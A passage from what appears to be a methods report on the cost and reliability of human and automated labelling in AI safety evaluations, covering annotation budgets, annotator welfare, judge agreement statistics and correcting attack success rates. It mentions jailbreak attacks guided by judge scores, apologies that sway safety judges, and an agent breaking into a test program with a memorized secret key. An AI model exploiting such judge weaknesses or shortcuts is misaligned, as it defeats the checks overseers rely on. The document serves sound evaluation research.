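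Labels also go out of date. If a new harm policy affects a fifth of the 1,000 transcripts, relabelling those costs about $14,000 plus the cost of new instructions, but researchers who can't tell which ones are affected have to pay $70,000 to reread them all. Detailed labels make some changes free. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) stored a score from 1 to 10 for each of the 11,100 responses to jailbreak attacks in HAJailBench (*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*), so they can move the cut-off for "harmful" without paying anyone again, though a new definition of harm would still require new labels.

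Mistakes in the instructions can waste work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the prompt for one part of a virology task left out a section that 3 of the 10 grading criteria depended on, so the researchers could score people's answers on only the other 7.

### Reading long transcripts

The time per transcript depends heavily on what the annotator has to do:

| Study | Task | Time per item |
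|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues | Check errors that a judge has already flagged | 20–30 minutes |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* | Read a customer-service call and trace its errors | 24–36 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Find and classify every error | 30–40 minutes |
| *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* | Compare two plans for testing an agent, with their code | 68 minutes |
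| Deshpande and colleagues | Find every error, with four rounds of verification | 110–120 minutes |

The lowest figure comes from *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), which employed three data scientists with over ten years' experience each. The annotators skipped any transcript in which no judge had flagged an error. This saved time, but it means the labels can be used to measure only the judges' precision, not their sensitivity. Only 15 of the 225 transcripts went to all three annotators, and the rest had one label each.

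Pisupati and colleagues also cite two hours as the time people need to annotate a SWE-bench transcript. That is the total in *TRAIL*, where the first annotation took 40 minutes and each of four verification rounds added 20. Verification therefore took twice as long as the original annotation, but reviewers changed between 5% and 6% of the steps in the transcripts that Deshpande and colleagues used to measure agreement. A project with a fixed budget would probably learn more by using most of the verification time to annotate additional transcripts.

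*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an evaluator got through 10 to 15 calls in a working day of roughly six hours. A specialist who spent 40 minutes on each programming transcript would finish nine in the same time, so ten specialists would need about 22 working days for the 2,000 readings in the budget above.

Many transcripts are too long to read in 40 minutes. The failed transcripts in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for information, averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process). If most of that were ordinary prose, it would be nearly 49,000 words and take over three hours to read. *SearchAuditor* used Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest where the errors were, and an annotator then checked each suggestion against the transcript. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used the same model to draft labels for coding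 agents' transcripts, which contained more than 63,000 steps, and two people reviewed every failed run.

A model-written draft saves annotators time, but it can sway them, just as seeing a judge's verdict can. *SearchAuditor* excluded the drafting model from the models it tested, so no model could score well by agreeing with its own drafts. This doesn't remove errors that several models share. Having people label a small random sample without drafts would show how much the drafts change their answers.

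Some evaluations produce too much text for any person to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites runs of 100 million to a billion tokens per task. At 240 words a minute, one person would need more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read 100 million tokens.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts people must read to check a benchmark for flaws such as leaked answers. If reviewers catch 80% of flaws and find none in 75 transcripts, they can rule out a flaw rate above 5%. At the specialist rate above, reading each transcript once would cost $2,500. Measuring how many flaws an automated scanner catches takes about 100 confirmed examples. If a tenth of transcripts contain a flaw, people must read about 1,000 to find that many, which would cost roughly $33,000. The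 team included extra transcripts that its scanners had flagged and still struggled to reach 100 examples.

Reading only part of each transcript lets researchers check more transcripts on the same budget. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading some transcripts in full, only the start and end of others, and about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. It also recommends looking at runs that hit an error or a length limit, and at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. These are good ways to find problems, but to estimate the rate of harmful behaviour, researchers must also read a random sample in full, because an agent can do something harmful in the middle of an otherwise ordinary run.

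### What benchmark projects spent

Large published totals of expert hours often work out to little time per item. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 450 hours of expert work on a test of whether models notice contradictions between pictures and text. The benchmark has 14,690 question-answer pairs, so that is under two minutes per pair. Three reviewers also checked 40% of the pairs, which makes about 17,600 separate checks. Even if the experts had spent all 450 hours on those checks, they would have had about 92 seconds for each and no time to write the hardest questions, which they did by hand.

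*H2HMem* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on remembering long conversations. Six undergraduates spent 80 hours reviewing images and 40 hours checking 2,236 question-answer pairs. Two of them checked each pair independently, which allows each person about 32 seconds per pair. In that time they had to decide whether a conversation averaging 283 rounds of dialogue supported that answer and no other. They probably relied on the passage each question came from, and so would have missed a contradiction elsewhere.

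The students received $1 an hour, so all 120 hours cost $120. The same work would have cost $1,440 at the crowdworkers' rate of $12 an hour, and $6,000 at $50 an hour. Hours are therefore a better guide than money for planning a similar project.

Other projects took longer per item. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents that help answer expert-level questions, paid $7 an hour. Each question took ten minutes to annotate and four to validate, or about $1.63 per question. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) reports annotation costs of about $14,000 for a Korean professional benchmark. Eight full days' work by 23 people at the stated $8.83 an hour would account for nearly all of that. Their instructions dealt with converting PDF documents into structured text, so preparing items can cost as much as judging them.

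Hiring professionals raises the cost, though less than one might expect. *ExpertQA* (2023) recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years' experience in their fields. They earned $15 an hour and spent nearly 14 minutes on each question-answer pair, or about $3.46 per pair. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean its questions, an average of about $1,280 per expert. It then had 18 experts check the automated judge.

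Rates for some specialists are far higher. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, an oncologist who took as long as the *ExpertQA* annotators would cost about $115 per answer, so 200 answers with two labels each would cost about $46,000.

Some professionals also work unpaid. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), two licensed counsellors and two doctoral researchers volunteered, while two experienced annotators were paid. The paper gives a rate of 20 yuan an hour, a little under $3, but also says that pay depended on the number of examples. Paying by the example rewards people for hurrying, a poor incentive when they are judging whether a reply could endanger someone in distress. A team that couldn't find volunteers would need a much larger budget to repeat the study.

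### Exposure to disturbing material

Safety annotators read threats, abuse and instructions for violence, and efficient sampling exposes them to more of this material. A random sample of 200 responses from the worked example would contain about 7 harmful ones, while the more precise sample of 100 flagged and 100 passed responses would contain about 38. Exposure also depends on which attack the annotators label. In HAJailBench, the share of harmful responses ranged from 5% for plain harmful requests to 59% for the most successful attack.

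Lin and colleagues recommend briefing annotators, letting them opt out, and giving them someone to turn to in severe cases, but offer no evidence of how well these measures work. Their own annotators were volunteers in what the paper calls an internal author workflow. It is easier for a researcher to hand an upsetting response to a colleague than for a crowdworker whose pay depends on finishing the batch.

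Protections for annotators raise the hourly rate in the cost formula. If annotators spend a quarter of their paid time on breaks and support, each hour of labelling costs a third more. In the budget for 1,000 short responses, that adds about $455 to a total of $3,777. It would add about $22,000 to the budget for transcripts, but few transcripts are likely to be disturbing throughout. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave out breaks when people label short harmful texts.

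Limits on daily work add more time than expense. *MRMR* recommended no more than ten questions a day, less than two hours' work, to reduce pressure on its annotators, and *LLMEval-Fair* spread each expert's tasks over 30 to 60 days to prevent mistakes from fatigue. A limit seems even more useful for disturbing content, which neither paper mainly dealt with. If annotators can opt out of the worst responses, someone else needs to label them, or the benchmark loses the cases that matter most.

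### Scarce and sensitive expertise

For some harms, paying annotators is not enough to get reliable labels. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments on viruses. Its 322 questions required help from 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1%, even on questions chosen from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8%.

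A majority vote among three virologists with that accuracy would be right only about 12% of the time if their errors were independent. Reviewers should do better than this, because checking a proposed answer with its explanation is easier than producing one from nothing. But a developer who hires just any virologist to judge whether a model's advice would work may still get little more than a guess, because the reviewer needs to have used the particular technique involved.

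Cyberattacks raise similar difficulties. In one transcript that Mohl and colleagues reviewed, an agent broke into a program using a secret key it had apparently memorized from its training data. The human grader could not decide whether this spoiled the test or was a legitimate use of public knowledge. To decide, a reviewer has to know how attackers normally find such keys and what the benchmark's designers meant to measure.

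These experts also see dangerous material. An expert who can confirm that a model's instructions for modifying a virus would work could also use them, so developers have reason to vet reviewers and restrict access. Open crowdsourcing platforms are therefore a bad place for this work, and there is a reason not to collect ten labels per item, since ten people would then have read the instructions.

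Lower-paid annotators can save expert time by screening responses first. In the earlier table of voting rules, three annotators read 10,000 responses and passed on the 1,053 that at least one of them had called harmful. At one minute per label and $12 an hour, their work costs $6,000. If an expert at $500 an hour then spends five minutes on each of the 1,053 responses, the total is about $50,000, compared with about $417,000 for an expert to read all 10,000. This approach works only for harms that the annotators can recognise.

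### The price of automated judging

*Who Annotates in NLP?* audits how research papers describe their annotation work. People read papers and recorded the details reported for 72 annotation tasks, which cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro then did the same for 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 per task.

The two costs in *Who Annotates in NLP?* cover different work. The €6,300 paid for two independent readings and adjudication. The team had also worked out the 26 categories through pilots and long discussions, and then gave the model the finished list. Most importantly, the researchers could trust the model's output only because they had compared it with the 72 human-labelled tasks. Together, the two sums come to about €5.50 per model-labelled task. That is still a large saving, but it depends on having thousands of tasks to spread the human work across.

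The number of hours covered by the €6,300 is also unclear. The paper reports about 10 hours in total for the professors and about 50 hours "each" for the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students. If that means 50 hours per group, the work took 160 hours at about €39 an hour, a plausible rate for university staff. If it means 50 hours per person, the rate was only about €12 an hour.

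Replacing human scorers with models can save less than claimed when people still have to check part of the work. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that three people need about 35 hours to score 100 five-minute conversations on eight scales, whereas two models do it for a few dollars. It puts the saving at around a hundredfold, even if people still score every conversation on the two most disputed scales. But they would have to listen to every conversation to do so, which takes one person more than eight hours and three people 25 hours in total, so most of the claimed saving disappears.

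The price of labelling short texts with AI depends mainly on the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 TikTok comments for $28, or a tenth of a cent each. The paper puts the cost of human labels at roughly ten times as much, but the model labelled five times as many comments, and the difference per label is nearly eightyfold. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studied the labelling of opinions about particular features of a product or service, found a much smaller difference for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Its estimated cost was $0.36 per example, compared with £0.41 (about $0.55) for three crowdworkers. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most about a quarter of a cent per example.

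Lin and colleagues priced several safety judges on HAJailBench at rates from July and August 2025. In their own method, one copy of a small model argues that a response is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. The table scales their prices up to 10,000 verdicts:

| Judge | Cost of 10,000 verdicts | Cohen's kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no debate | $9.03 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate | $4.13 | 0.73 |
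| Qwen3-14B, one round | $2.87 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | $1.24 | 0.57 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, a trained safety classifier | $0.12 | −0.01 |

Debate improved the small model's agreement with people up to the third round, after which further rounds cost more and helped less. The comparison may favor GPT-4o because human labels that differed sharply from its scores went to two more annotators, while mistakes that the first annotator shared with the judges could remain.

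Ten thousand verdicts from the most expensive judge in the table cost less than one hour of a crowdworker's time. In the worked example, switching from GPT-4o to the debating model would save $4.90, while the 200 responses needed to check either judge cost $80 in wages, not counting screening or instructions. For a benchmark of that size, the saving does not justify using a less accurate judge. The saving becomes noticeable when an attack uses the judge to guide its search. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so 100 requests could need a million verdicts, which would cost $903 with GPT-4o and $413 with the debating model.

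Long transcripts also cost more to judge automatically. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives a price of $21 per million input tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro. At that price, reading one average transcript from *SearchAuditor* costs about $1.37, compared with $33 for a specialist who spends 40 minutes on it. A run of 100 million tokens would cost about $2,100 to read once, even if the judge could process it in pieces without losing information about the agent's earlier actions.

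## How well automated safety judges match people

To check an automated judge, researchers usually have people label a few hundred responses and compare the judge's labels with the majority or adjudicated human label. They accept the judge if it agrees with that label about as well as the people agree with each other.

The judge in the worked example passes this check. It agrees with the adjudicated labels on 94.5% of the 200 responses, and the two annotators agree with each other on 95%. Its Cohen's kappa is 0.50, higher than the annotators' 0.42. But only 6 of the 16 responses it flags are harmful according to the adjudicated labels, and it labels 8% of all responses harmful when the adjudicated rate is 3.5%.

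### Agreement depends on the prompts

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) includes one of the larger checks of this kind. The benchmark tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data. Each of its 270 scenarios comes in five versions: four requests for misconduct, ranging from "most overt" to "most covert", and one legitimate request. GPT-5.5 judged 21,600 responses from 16 models. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of these responses, 200 for each version, and 997 were usable.

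The judge agreed with the majority of the three people on 90.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.857. Fleiss' kappa among the people was 0.878, so the judge looks almost as reliable as a person. But both coefficients seem inflated. Responses to misconduct requests were labelled "compliance" or "refusal", and responses to legitimate requests were labelled "helpful compliance" or "false refusal". The published figures fit a calculation that treats these as four separate labels, which counts distinguishing the two kinds of request as part of the agreement. For the misconduct requests alone, kappa is roughly 0.77 for the judge and 0.81 for the people.

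The results also varied widely between versions:

| Version of the request | All three people agreed | Fleiss' kappa, people | Judge agreed with majority | Cohen's kappa, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 0.618 | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 0.898 | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 0.657 | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 0.898 | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Legitimate | 98.0% | 0.839 | 99.0% | 0.870 |

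The judge did worst on covert requests but very well on the most covert ones, so hidden misconduct alone can't explain the difficulty. The form of the request probably matters more. The researchers wrote the most overt and the covert versions by hand, often as questions about whether something was acceptable or how to present it. An AI model then produced the overt and most covert versions by rewriting these as requests for a finished product, such as a row of results. A response either supplies the row or doesn't, but advice on how to present a result can be partly improper, and people also disagreed about such advice.

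The judge classified 45.4% of the models' responses to covert requests as refusals. That rate could be wrong by 22 percentage points if all the judge's errors were in the same direction. A reader would not expect so large an error from the overall kappa of 0.857.

Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, agreed with the majority slightly more often, on 91.5% of the responses it judged. But it returned no valid verdict on 24 of the 997 responses, including 13 answers to covert requests. If all 24 count as failures, its agreement falls to 89.3%, below that of GPT-5.5.

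### What a rank correlation leaves out

When a judge gives a score instead of a label, researchers often report a rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge and people rank the responses in the same order. Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour such as self-preservation, scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 candidate judges with the human scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

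With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, and three or four per behaviour are too few to show whether the judge is reliable on any particular one. Picking the best of 11 judges on the same transcripts also tends to overstate the winner's score. The researchers finished adjusting the judge's instructions before they labelled the transcripts, which is good practice. But they based those adjustments on the failures of the two Claude models, and they say this probably helped those models rank highest.

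A judge can also be consistently too harsh and still have a high rank correlation with people. Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. If a judge gave 7s and 8s where people gave 5s and 6s, and raised the higher scores to match, it would rank the transcripts in almost the same order but report far more misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues partly dealt with this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found that agreement was most consistent at the low and high ends.

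In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models grade answers against a reference answer. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but nine of those 36 failed a second test based on Cohen's kappa with individual people. Grading against a reference answer is a different task from judging harm, so this is evidence about how agreement is measured more than about safety judges.

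Bloom's developers also ran a check that doesn't depend on human scores. They instructed models to display ten odd behaviours and tested whether these models scored higher than the same models without the instructions. The scores separated clearly for nine behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often. This is evidence that the whole system can detect a strong tendency, but it doesn't show that the judge can count rare cases accurately.

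### Why a consensus label flatters the judge

Errors by either person reduce the agreement between two people. A majority label contains fewer errors than one person's label, so it is easier for a judge to agree with. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. Two people will agree 68% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the majority of three people 74% of the time, and so appear better than a person. A judge that is right only 73% of the time will agree with the majority 68% of the time, and so appear equal to a person.

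*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with five people who had each labelled whether one sentence followed from the other in a large set of sentence pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the model's label. The model's apparent advantage came from items that had divided the people. Where four of the five agreed, alpha was 0.39 among the people and 0.66 between the majority label and the model's. On the 58% of items where all five agreed, the people's alpha was 1.00 and the model's was 0.83, because the model contradicted about 11% of the unanimous labels.

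Comparing the model with the figure of 1.00 is unfair, because the researchers had selected the items on which these five people happened to agree. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with some of those labels. Still, ambiguity is a weak explanation for the model's disagreement with five people who all gave the same answer.

Comparing each annotator with the consensus creates the opposite problem, because it favors the annotators. In the worked example, the two annotators match the adjudicated labels on 97.5% of responses on average, compared with 94.5% for the judge. But whenever the annotators agreed, their shared label became the adjudicated one, so they could be marked wrong only on the 10 responses where they disagreed.

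Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the comparison fair by leaving out one annotator at a time. For each item, the test counts how many of the remaining annotators agreed with the judge and how many agreed with the person left out. If three people label a response "harmful", "harmful" and "harmless", and the judge says "harmful", the judge beats the third person by two matches to none and ties with each of the first two at one match each.

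For annotator $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that annotator if a statistical test supports:

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.2 if they are experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators after a correction for running several tests. The method needs three or more annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompting, but none of the datasets was about harmful responses.

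When harmful responses are rare, the basic test can pass a judge that never flags anything. The annotators in the earlier table on voting rules each catch 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 2.5% of harmless ones. If 3.5% of responses are harmful, a judge that flags nothing would beat a left-out annotator on 2.4% of responses, lose on 1.8% and tie on the rest. It would pass the test easily with 100 responses. Even against perfect annotators, it would lose on only 3.5% of responses, well within a margin of 10%. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version for uneven labels, and a safety study should use it or include many more harmful responses in its sample.

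A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a set margin, which by default lets disagreement (1 minus alpha) rise by at most 10%. In the example above, replacing one of three annotators with the judge that passes everything would cut alpha from 0.41 to 0.19, far below the minimum of 0.35.

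This version also works when different people label different items, as is common with crowdworkers. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often sufficient. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default instructions, and in 95 with the best instructions for each judge. A pass means the judge can stand in for a typical annotator in that group. If the annotators all lack the same knowledge, a judge with the same gap can still pass.

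### Judges under attack

The studies so far mostly use responses written in ordinary prose. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead examines responses to attacks, which can distort a model's writing. The researchers used five methods, from sending the harmful request unchanged to searching through many altered versions of it. One method used a judge's scores to guide the search. They tested four judges that other teams had built or trained for safety work, including LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

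For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 of their 6,642 human-labelled responses so that every combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Guessing would therefore be right half the time, and the judges did only slightly better on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. For unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's responses and was 58% on another's.

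A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. One of the judges, JailJudge, gives each response a score. It scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one from the same model 48% to 64% of the time, depending on which of the five attacks was used. Guessing would give 50%.

Mistakes in the human labels are unlikely to explain results this poor. A quality check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement. If 5% of all 6,642 labels were wrong at random, nearly a fifth of the responses labelled harmful would be harmless, because harmless responses were far more common. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced set. Because the check was small, the true error rate could be as high as 12%, but even then a perfect judge would score about 75%.

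Some of the gap may come from different definitions of harm. The annotators judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its help would work. Their scale also put "incomplete information" just below the cutoff and "incomplete instructions" just above it. A judge that scores whether the help is usable could differ from these labels without being wrong.

### The effect of labelling only flagged responses

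People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so their labels can't show how many harmful responses it missed. They confirmed only 22% of its flags. The paper suggests 78% because its percentages are swapped.

The selection also makes the balanced set unusually hard, because one judge had already wrongly flagged all of its harmless responses and the plain refusals that any judge would recognise were gone. The judge in the worked example is right on 94.5% of all responses. But if researchers kept only the responses it flagged, and balanced them between harmful and harmless, its accuracy would be exactly 50%, because it had flagged all of them. The same would be true of any judge, however accurate it was overall.

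The four judges in the study were not used to choose the sample, so they could have scored higher. A second judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the one in the worked example, but with unrelated mistakes, would correctly mark most of the first judge's false alarms as safe and score about 90% on the balanced set. The four judges scored close to 50%, which suggests that they make many of the same mistakes as StrongREJECT. Using one of them to check a response to an attack that StrongREJECT has already flagged is nearly useless.

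If a judge were right on half of the 8% of responses flagged in the worked example and on 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 95%. The audit therefore doesn't support the broader claim that safety judges are right only half the time. This also helps explain how older validation studies could report high agreement, and both kinds of result can be correct. Accuracy on the flagged responses matters more for a reported attack success rate, because that rate is calculated from the number of flags.

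The audit is also limited as evidence about current systems, because it covers four open models that were already out of date when the paper appeared, and its judges are mostly small classifiers. GPT-5.5 did much better in Meguimtsop and colleagues' check, but that check used readable answers to ordinary-looking requests. Neither study tests a recent general-purpose judge on text that an attack has distorted.

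### Attack success rates after correction

Many studies count an attack as successful on a request if a judge flags any of its attempts. This turns a small rate of false alarms into a large error. If a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of its responses, the chance of at least one flag in $n$ independent attempts is:

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a judge raises one false alarm per thousand responses, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one false success 63% of the time, and 10,000 attempts almost always would. An attack can therefore seem to improve just by running longer.

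*A Coin Flip for Safety* estimates the effect of false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In the case it highlights, this adjustment moved a method that makes many attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. The original ranking mostly reflected how often the judge wrongly counted each attack as a success.

The corrected rates are rough because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can only lower a rate. In the worked example, it would reduce the reported 8% to 3%, slightly below the true 3.5%. The error would be larger with a judge that missed more harmful responses. Better formulas also use the judge's sensitivity, which this audit didn't measure.

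Multiplying by precision also treats a request with one flag like a request with twenty. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, at least one of five flags would be right 70% of the time, and at least one of ten 91% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request. But flags on the same request are unlikely to be independent. If a model always refuses a request, a hundred flags on it will all be wrong, so people should still read some of them.

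### Panels of judges

Researchers sometimes combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. As with human annotators, this works only if the mistakes differ. On the covert requests in *SciIntBench*, the two judges agreed with each other on 92.4% of responses but with the human majority on only about 77%. If the same rates held in the human-labelled sample, a panel of the two would have been unanimously wrong on about 19% of the responses, or about 70% of those that at least one judge got wrong.

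The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also shared mistakes. For several of the 100 requests, they were almost unanimous on average but often contradicted the human labels. The researchers collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. If these came from the balanced set of 2,746 responses, they made up 35% of it. With four independent judges who were each right 55% of the time, the share would be about 24%. A judge that was right 59% of the time overall was right only 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong.

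The same study includes a set of 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Using only these requests raises average accuracy to 70%, from a starting figure that the paper gives as both 57% and 53%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers picked the requests using the same results they report. A benchmark limited to such requests would also leave out the harms that judges are worst at recognising, and a model could be unsafe on those.

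Some benchmarks take their reference labels from a panel of models. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models label prompts and responses in 13 languages and kept an item only if at least four agreed. They then sampled 20 items of each of four types in every language and had ten people label each one. On average, people agreed with the panel's labels 81.6% of the time. That average could mean that people occasionally misjudged items the panel had labelled correctly, or that nearly everyone rejected about 18% of the panel's labels. With ten human labels per item, the researchers could distinguish between these explanations.

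Dropping items the panel disagreed on also removes many borderline cases but keeps mistakes the models share. A new safety classifier that makes the same mistakes will then get credit for them.

### Wording that sways judges

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Models usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge could do well on ordinary responses by treating apologies as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by adding an apology to the start of a response and leaving the rest, including the harmful content, unchanged. They then asked 11 judges which version was safer, or whether it was a tie.

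The judges compared pairs of answers in which one version was apologetic, and the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version more often than the other, by a margin of 97% of all pairs. The margin for GPT-4o was 83%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R favored the other version by 49%.

Apologies had a smaller effect in a more realistic test, where the two responses came from different models. When the researchers added apologies to one model's responses, its win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points. Real differences in content evidently offset some of the effect of wording. Changing the order of the responses moved win rates by up to 29 points. Adding a fake source generally made a response look less safe, and making it longer had little effect.

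These tests matter because a judge's agreement with people didn't predict how much such changes would affect it. Overall, the judges agreed with the majority of three people 62% to 71% of the time, and larger models usually agreed more. Yet GPT-4 Turbo, one of the larger models, was the most affected by an apology. A validation sample of ordinary responses can't reveal this weakness if nearly all the apologies in it belong to real refusals.

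Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got the best results from a panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was much steadier than most single judges but still reacted to apologies and to the order of the two responses. These effects may differ in size for current judges, since the judges tested are all from 2024 or earlier, and for judges that flag single responses, since these chose the safer of two. If an apology makes a flagging judge more lenient, the judge will miss harmful responses, and an audit of flagged responses can't find those errors.

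### What a validation sample must cover

A validation result applies to new data only if the sample resembles that data in the ways that affect the judge. For a safety benchmark, these include the models under test, the attacks, the types of harm and the languages. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and reporting in how many the judge passes. For example, in one of their datasets, every model that could process images passed when judging the colours of skin lesions, but they struggled with the lesions' shape.

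Checking a judge separately on each combination of model and attack takes many labels. Estimating a sensitivity of about 86% to within ten points takes 47 harmful responses, so four models and five attacks, which make 20 combinations, would need 940. If 3.5% of responses were harmful, people might have to read about 27,000 random responses to find that many. A more realistic plan is to label some responses from every combination, look for large differences, and use the remaining labels where the judge seems weakest.

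The sample must include randomly chosen responses that the judge passed, as well as responses it flagged. For a new attack, researchers could have people label 100 flagged and 100 passed responses. The flagged responses would give the judge's precision to within about ten percentage points. If none of the passed responses were harmful, the rule of three would give an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3% on the share of harmful responses among all those the judge passed. Labeling this many responses costs little if they are short, and it gives better evidence of how well the judge works on the new attack than a high kappa from someone else's benchmark.

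Researchers also need to test the judge exactly as they will use it, with the same model version, instructions and cutoff. Some judges give different answers to the same input. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same comparisons, and Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5's repeated scores for the same transcript varied much more than those of Claude models. Running the judge several times on part of the sample shows how much of its disagreement with people comes from this inconsistency.

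Testing whether wording changes a judge's verdict takes hardly any extra human labels. If people have already labelled a response harmful, adding an apology to the front doesn't make it harmless, so any change in the verdict is an error. Researchers can run thousands of these tests and pay only for the judge's verdicts. They can also test the odd spelling and broken sentences that attacks produce, as long as a person checks that the altered responses still mean the same thing.

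## Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

In the worked example, the judge flagged 8% of 10,000 responses as harmful, but people found only 3.5% of a random sample of 200 to be harmful. Researchers could publish the 3.5% alone, but the judge's verdicts still contain some information, and two statistical methods combine them with the human labels. The older method can make the estimate worse when harm is rare. In this example, the newer one improves the estimate about as much as 100 extra human labels would, provided that people labelled a random sample of the same responses.

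### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The older method comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to automated judges. A judge's flags come from two sources, the harmful responses that it catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful responses, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of responses that it flags is:

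$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity 95%, close to the estimates of 6 in 7 and 183 in 193 from the labelled sample. The corrected rate is then 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or 3.5%. About 353 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 318 of them. It also wrongly flags 482 of the other 9,647, for a total of 800 flags. With these error rates, the judge overestimates the rate of harmful responses whenever the true rate is below one third, the point at which its misses and false alarms cancel out.

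The correction depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity when harm is rare. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall from 3.5% to 2.4%. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only to 4.0%.

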